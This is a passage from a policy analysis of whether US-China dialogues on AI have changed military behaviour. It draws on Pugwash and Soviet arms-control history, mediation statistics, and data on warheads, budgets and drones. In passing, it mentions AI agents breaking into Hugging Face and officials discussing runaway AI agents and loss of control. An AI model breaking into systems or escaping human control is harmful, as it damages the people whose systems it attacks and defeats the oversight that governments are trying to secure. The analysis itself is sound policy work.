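In April 1972, a month before the missile treaty, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons. According to British Pugwash, the Pugwash conferences are widely credited with laying the foundations for this and other treaties. But the Soviet government then broke the convention on a huge scale by expanding its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian research.

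Violations of the Biological Weapons Convention were easier to hide than violations of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A missile defence system needs large radars and launch sites, which satellites can photograph. In 1983, American intelligence found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the missile treaty, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. A laboratory that makes a biological weapon can look much like one that makes a vaccine, and the biological convention did not provide for routine inspections.

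Soviet leaders also had more to gain from cheating on biological weapons. They may have thought missile defence was useless, but they evidently thought biological weapons were worth a great deal of money and secrecy. More contact between experts might have eased Soviet suspicions about American biodefence research. It might also have misled the Americans, because a Soviet biologist who did not know about the secret programme could have sincerely told them it did not exist.

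### A statistical study of mediation

Case studies don't settle whether unofficial talks usually help. *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) compared official, unofficial and combined mediation by outsiders across many conflicts. Official mediation was generally the most effective single approach, which Böhmelt attributed to governments' greater leverage and resources. Combining official and unofficial mediation could work better than using either alone, and the factor of about 1.2 that Ruhl cites is the combined approach's advantage over official mediation. For example, if official mediation succeeded in 40% of cases, adding unofficial talks would be associated with success in 48%.

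Conflicts that attract mediators differ from those that do not. Böhmelt tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each conflict is to receive mediation and uses that estimate when comparing results. This is better than simply comparing success rates, but it does not necessarily explain why some mediated conflicts attracted both officials and unofficial experts.

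Suppose official mediation succeeds in 60% of easy disputes and 30% of hard ones, and adding unofficial talks has no effect. If 60% of the disputes that receive both are easy, the combined efforts succeed 48% of the time. If only a third of the disputes that receive official mediation alone are easy, mediation succeeds 40% of the time. The combined efforts would look 1.2 times as effective only because they dealt with easier disputes.

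The study also covers a different activity, mediation, in which an outsider tries to settle other people's conflict. Pugwash mostly brought together experts from the rival countries, as today's US-China dialogues do, and those experts were often trying to prevent a war. The factor of 1.2 is therefore little use for predicting what a US-China dialogue will achieve.

### What carries over to China

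Ruhl argues from Evangelista's account of the Soviet Union that a centralised state can adopt an outside idea quickly. The clearest example is Mikhail Gorbachev. According to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), Gorbachev told the Pugwash leader Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. China also has a Politburo and a general secretary, and Xi has concentrated power further, so an idea he accepted could probably become policy quickly.

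The same structure can stop an idea just as quickly. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had far better access than most scientists, but when he asked Khrushchev for fewer high-yield tests, Khrushchev ignored him. Sakharov later became a dissident.

Economic differences also weaken the analogy. In a review of *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) rejects the view that American military spending drove the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy and left Gorbachev little choice but to change course. But lack of money may still have made Gorbachev more willing to listen to scientists who wanted to end the arms race. China's economy is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was, and China can afford to keep competing.

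Chinese scientists are also far less isolated than Soviet scientists were. In 1957, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other opportunities to discuss nuclear policy. Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts for basic figures about the balance of forces, because their own government kept those figures secret. Chinese AI researchers can read American papers the day they appear, and many have studied or worked abroad. A dialogue is therefore less likely to show them technical arguments they would not otherwise see. It may add more on military subjects, which both governments keep secret.

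The Soviet Union negotiated over missiles when its forces were approaching the size of America's, and an agreement confirmed its status as an equal. China has a much smaller nuclear arsenal and refuses to join negotiations on limits. In 1996 Kubbig wrote that it was difficult to identify common political interests with China, and saw striking parallels with US-Soviet relations in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union signed its first major arms control treaties within about a decade of that period, but the United States and China still have no bilateral treaty limiting weapons thirty years after Kubbig made the comparison.

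Kubbig thought Pugwash had succeeded because it raised an important subject at the right moment, built lasting networks and looked for common interests. Martin adds that Soviet leaders were already inclined to accept limits on missile defence. This suggests that dialogues on AI will do best with measures that the US and Chinese governments are already inclined to accept. Soviet leaders may have doubted that missile defence was useful, but neither government doubts that AI is, so it will be harder to persuade them to accept broad limits on it.

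AI is also harder to monitor than missiles, because satellites cannot photograph software. It is closer to biological research, where the Soviet Union cheated for years. Large data centres are visible, though, and engineers could try a modern version of the black box in them. Sealed devices would record how much computing power a company uses to train a model. They might reveal that someone had trained a very large model, but not what the model could do or who was using it.

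## Whether US-China dialogue has changed what the two states do

Historians still disagree about what Pugwash changed, even after decades of study. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began only in October 2019, and both governments keep most of the relevant records secret. But public evidence can show how far the effects of talks have reached. Meetings are the easiest result to achieve. Changing what a government says is harder, and changing its rules, budgets or procedures is harder still. Changes in weapons and deployments would do the most to prevent a war.

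These changes are evidence for dialogue only if they would not have happened without it. In September 2015, for example, Xi promised President Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets. The following June, the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise and soon after the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

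Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said in the 2025 Brookings discussion that governments had spent years on norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace but could not verify compliance, so they ended up accusing each other of violations. He thinks AI talks have a better chance if they focus on technical safety, because neither side wants a system it cannot control.

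### How far the effects have reached

| What changed | Clearest result since 2019 | Would it probably have happened without talks? |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Two known official sessions on AI and 14 rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | No, but a meeting is only useful if something follows from it |
| Official words | China affirmed human control over nuclear use at Lima | Probably not in 2024 |
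| Rules, budgets and procedures | The two militaries resumed regular contact after Woodside | Perhaps, but later |
| Weapons and deployments | Chinese pilots made fewer dangerous approaches to American aircraft after Woodside | Unclear |

The evidence that dialogue has had an effect is strongest for official statements. Two months before the two presidents jointly affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in Lima, China had declined to endorse similar language in Seoul, and the presidents could hardly have made a joint affirmation without talks. The American position changed much less, since the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions.

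The same policy explains why an American law enacted a month after the Lima summit probably didn't result from it. The annual defence act of December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Members of Congress had already introduced a bill against automated launch in April 2023, before Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI.

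There is even less public evidence about China's rules. When an audience member asked the Brookings panel how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, Jacquelyn Schneider said that the United States had published its policies on using AI in conflict, while the participants were "still waiting" for similar statements from China. China has told the United Nations what it thinks a treaty should ban, but it has not published an equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The public therefore cannot tell whether years of dialogue have changed the rules that Chinese officers follow.

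The resumption of military contacts is a real change in procedure, but much of it only restored contacts lost in 2022. The call between regional commanders in September 2024 is closer to a net gain. None of these contacts was specifically about AI.

The newer results are also only official statements so far. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced an incident channel, and Bessent described an understanding on military AI after Shenzhen, but neither has led to published rules or procedures.

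### The military record since 2019

Most measures of military competition have risen whether or not official talks were taking place. The table's warhead figures are SIPRI's estimates for January of each year. The flight figures, based on reports by Taiwan's defence ministry, are for flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, an area beyond its airspace where it asks aircraft to identify themselves.

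| Measure | At the start | Year of the Woodside summit | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese nuclear warheads | 290 (2019) | 410 (2023) | 620 (2026) |
| China's official defence budget, in yuan | 1.19 trillion (2019) | 1.55 trillion (2023) | 1.78 trillion (2025) |
| Chinese military flights into Taiwan's zone | about 380 (2020) | about 1,700 (2023) | over 3,700 (2025) |
| Pentagon budget request for AI | $0.9 billion (fiscal 2020) | $1.8 billion (fiscal 2024) | $1.8 billion (fiscal 2025) |

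China's defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, so its growth rate did not visibly change after the talks in Geneva and Lima. The budget does not show how much goes to AI.

#### AI and drones

The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, which shows how important these weapons have become to American planning. Its AI request stayed level between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, but this does not show restraint. The 2026 figure is not comparable with those earlier requests because it includes the drones themselves.

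In August 2023, three months before the Woodside summit, the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to offset China's advantage in numbers by fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered only hundreds. According to press reports, it fell short because systems were unreliable, expensive or slow to build. An analyst who looked only at the number delivered could mistake these problems for restraint.

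The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 told the armed forces to become "AI-first". It set up seven lead projects, including Swarm Forge, in which combat units and engineers test new ways of fighting with AI. The strategy argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. The founders of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had hoped to counter similar reasoning.

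The agreements of September 2026 also did not visibly slow American plans. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, five days after the White House published its agreement with China. The announcement doesn't contradict the agreement, which was about exchanging views and reporting incidents.

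Chinese doctrine has moved in the same direction. A defence white paper in July 2019, three months before the first unofficial round, said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In October 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. A military parade in Beijing in September 2025, ten months after Lima, included large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside fighters.

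Spending on these programmes is harder to trace. A Georgetown University study of Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 estimated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later Georgetown study found nearly 2,900 notices of AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, the years of the Woodside, Geneva and Lima meetings. The notices leave little doubt that the PLA kept buying AI while the two governments talked, though they do not prove that it fielded a weapon, and its most sensitive purchases never appear in public records.

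Lu gave a different account at Brookings, saying that China was very concerned about an arms race and had held back from one. Chinese officials may sincerely fear an arms race and still think they cannot risk stopping, and Pentagon officials could say the same about themselves.

#### Warheads

SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose by 90 warheads in 2023 and 100 in 2024, but by only 20 in 2025. Though the slowdown began soon after the Lima statement, production problems or the corruption purge in China's missile force are more plausible causes. The statement set no limit on warheads, and China had suspended its official nuclear talks with the United States four months before it was issued. The estimates are also too uncertain for one year's change to mean much.

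#### Encounters near Taiwan and in the air

The increase in flights near Taiwan is poor evidence about AI talks, because those talks were never meant to stop it. China uses the flights to pressure Taiwan's government. It also held large exercises around the island in May and October 2024 and in April and December 2025. The figures do show that better relations between Washington and Beijing have not reduced military activity around Taiwan, the most likely place for a war. More aircraft in the same area also increase the chance of an accident.

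The best candidate for a change in behaviour is a reported drop in dangerous Chinese intercepts of American aircraft. The Pentagon counted more than 180 in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. American commanders said in early 2024 that such intercepts had become much rarer since the Woodside summit.

Beijing seems to have decided to behave differently towards Americans, rather than training its pilots to be more careful around all aircraft. More careful training should have benefited allied aircraft too, but Chinese fighters released flares near an Australian helicopter in May 2024 and near an Australian patrol plane in February 2025.

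It is less clear that talks caused that decision. Beijing wanted a successful summit and may have told its pilots to avoid trouble for that reason. The Pentagon had also published photographs and videos of the intercepts in October 2023, which may have embarrassed China. Still, the episode shows that Chinese leaders can quickly make encounters in the air less dangerous, without giving up any aircraft, when they want better relations with Washington.

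### Restraint that the public could not see

Some effects of dialogue would be secret even if they were large. A government that dropped a plan to automate part of its nuclear warning system would probably not announce it, because the announcement would reveal what it had considered. The same is true of an order telling drone crews to hold fire near the other side's ships, or a decision not to break into a rival's nuclear command network. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a weapon is late because it is undergoing extra safety tests or because it doesn't work.

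The lack of visible restraint is therefore stronger evidence about some military activities than others. Satellites and radar would probably have revealed a halt in missile silo construction or in flights near Taiwan, so it is fairly safe to conclude that talks have stopped neither. For command software, rules of engagement and cyber operations, the public record would look much the same whether or not talks had any effect.

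Indirect evidence might eventually appear. For example, an inspector general's report could explain why the Pentagon delayed a programme, a Chinese tender could require a function that lets operators recall a drone, or a defector could describe an argument inside the PLA. This evidence would count in favour of dialogue only if it showed that officials had used something they learned from the other side. Chris Meserole claims that the early exchange of memos helped to counter calls for hasty deployment. That effect could be real but leave no public record.

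Secrecy can also hide failure, because a state's hidden actions may be less careful than its visible ones. A government might publicly affirm human control while a contractor builds a system that can operate without any human.

### What the lapse and revival suggest

Official AI talks stopped in 2025 and resumed in 2026 under a different American president. If the earlier dialogue had a lasting effect, some of its people, texts or proposals should have reappeared in the new talks. But alarm over new AI models may have been enough to bring the governments back, in which case they could have started again without using any of the earlier work.

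Few American officials have been involved in both the old talks and the new ones. Bessent was running a hedge fund when the two delegations met in Geneva. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, so the AI dialogue is one part of a much wider job. On the Chinese side, Xi himself is a very important link. He was at Woodside and Lima, and he took part in all three summits with Trump in 2026. American negotiators may have started afresh, but Xi had already accepted human control of nuclear decisions.

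The published texts show little direct borrowing. The September passages on AI do not mention Lima or the Geneva meeting, and they use none of the specialist terms from the experts' glossaries. But several proposals returned. The two governments had discussed an emergency channel for AI at Woodside, and the principle of human control came back in a broader form in Shenzhen. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that Bessent, before the September summit, listed runaway AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks the two sides had discussed. The Brookings-Tsinghua experts had discussed loss of control and misuse by such groups in Munich that February, before the alarm over the Mythos model.

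This is weak evidence that the earlier dialogue shaped the new talks, because a hotline and human control are obvious ideas. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it did. If a hotline had a 95% chance of appearing on the agenda with that influence and an 80% chance without it, seeing it there should raise their estimate only to about 54%.

Adopting a more unusual proposal would be stronger evidence that dialogue had influenced the two governments. Colin Kahl, for example, wants each country to promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems. If the governments had a 20% chance of making that promise with dialogue's influence and a 2% chance without it, then making it would raise the probability of influence from 50% to about 91%. So far neither government has announced anything that distinctive.

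The evidence that alarm was a cause is more direct. American officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that shared concern about Mythos had prompted the discussions. Even Sullivan, who has reason to emphasise the value of the dialogue he helped to build, said that the Trump administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks". ChinaTechNews reports that the September announcement followed weeks of growing calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation.

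A third explanation is that AI diplomacy benefited from a general thaw between the two governments. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) both report that economic officials handled the September talks on AI as part of trade consultations. An economist quoted by The Straits Times called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further American chip restrictions. Beijing might therefore agree to an AI dialogue partly to keep Trump friendly, even if it expects little from the dialogue.

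These explanations are compatible. New models probably made the talks urgent and the thaw made them politically possible, while earlier dialogue supplied some of the ideas. Events in 2025 don't show whether alarm or the thaw mattered more, because that spring the two countries were in a trade war and no model had yet caused the kind of concern that Mythos did. A better test may come after the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses and the AI talks continue, shared concern about AI is probably enough to sustain them, but if the talks stop too, the thaw was probably essential.

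When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the US and Chinese governments still had no emergency channel for AI. Continuous talks might not have produced one in time, but the long gap between official sessions made one much less likely.

### What participants and sceptics conclude

Sullivan called the Lima agreement "a breaking of the seal." It did show that the two governments could agree on something about AI. It is less clear that it made later agreements easier, because no new AI agreement followed for 18 months, and those that came in 2026 have other plausible causes. Sullivan also has an interest in claiming that it did, since this would add to his own achievements.

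Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, goes further. He said at Brookings that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The timing is consistent with this, because the teams published their glossaries in August 2024 and Biden and Xi met that November. But China declined the Seoul text in September, after the glossaries appeared, and the two presidents could have agreed on one plain sentence without them. Forrest also spoke as if the leaders had agreed to put a safe system in place, but the Lima sentence does not require one.

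Xiao Qian's judgement of the dialogue is more modest, although she helps run it. She said it had achieved its original aims of building a channel of communication and some understanding and trust among the experts. She also admitted that political tension has limited its progress, which is more credible than a claim of success because it goes against her interest.

Current officials also have reputations to protect. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, called the Shenzhen understanding on military AI one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the understanding.

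Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship allows. That looks accurate for rules, budgets and weapons, but it may already be slightly too pessimistic about official statements, because the understanding Bessent announced two months later went further than anything in the September texts. If both governments publish that understanding in matching language, it will confirm that he slightly underestimated them. McGuire has also argued for strict controls on chip sales to China, and people who favour pressure have some reason to play down what talks can achieve, although that does not make him wrong.

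The experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen summit thought that even an exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and how each side assesses the risks would be a success. Melanie Sisson did not expect a breakthrough but said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. By late November, neither government had publicly reported such an exchange.

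### How talks could do harm

#### False reassurance

People may believe that talks have removed a danger when they have not. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote that the two sides had agreed at Lima "to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons", which is much broader than what they affirmed. A legislator who relied on the newspaper's version might see no need to ask how the military tests AI in its warning systems.

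The understanding Bessent described could mislead people in the same way. If an American captain believed China had promised to keep a person in charge of every armed drone, he might let one come closer than he otherwise would. Governments could reduce this danger by stating what each agreement leaves out, but leaders who want credit for an agreement seldom draw attention to its gaps.

#### Concessions made to keep talks alive

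A government that values a dialogue may put off a sanction or stay silent about a violation for fear of losing it. Reports that Trump delayed tougher chip limits fit this pattern, but the new rule still came out just before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent's department helped write the rule, so he evidently did not think the AI dialogue required concessions on chips.

Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, with an American licence. Trump approved these sales in December 2025, five months before the two governments agreed to revive the AI talks. Critics might call the sales a concession for the sake of good relations, but any link between the sales and the talks is speculative.

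A concession on Taiwan would be more serious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, quotes Trump as saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". This was a return to the position of earlier presidents, including Biden, after the State Department removed the phrase from its website in February 2025. Beijing would like Washington to go further and say that it opposes independence. If an American president did so to protect an AI dialogue, China might conclude that the United States was less willing to defend Taiwan, and the dialogue would then have made war more likely.

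China could also make concessions that its leaders later regret, such as holding back a response to American chip controls. If they decided that restraint had gained them nothing, they might be less willing to talk during the next crisis.

#### Attention taken from unilateral safety measures

Each government can do a great deal to prevent accidents without the other's agreement. It can test weapons more thoroughly, train operators to question a machine's advice, and require AI companies to report dangerous failures. Talks would do harm if officials treated them as a substitute for this work or refused to act until the other government did.

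There is little sign so far that dialogue has changed what the two states do. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing by about half. The official AI talks had lapsed by then, so they cannot explain the decision. Rivalry is a more common excuse than dialogue for avoiding safety rules. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term for AI. Frudd also reports that Trump was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

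Talks may create pressure for action at home. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The United States could require this reporting by law without waiting for China, and American officials would then learn of dangerous failures sooner, even if nobody used the channel to Beijing.
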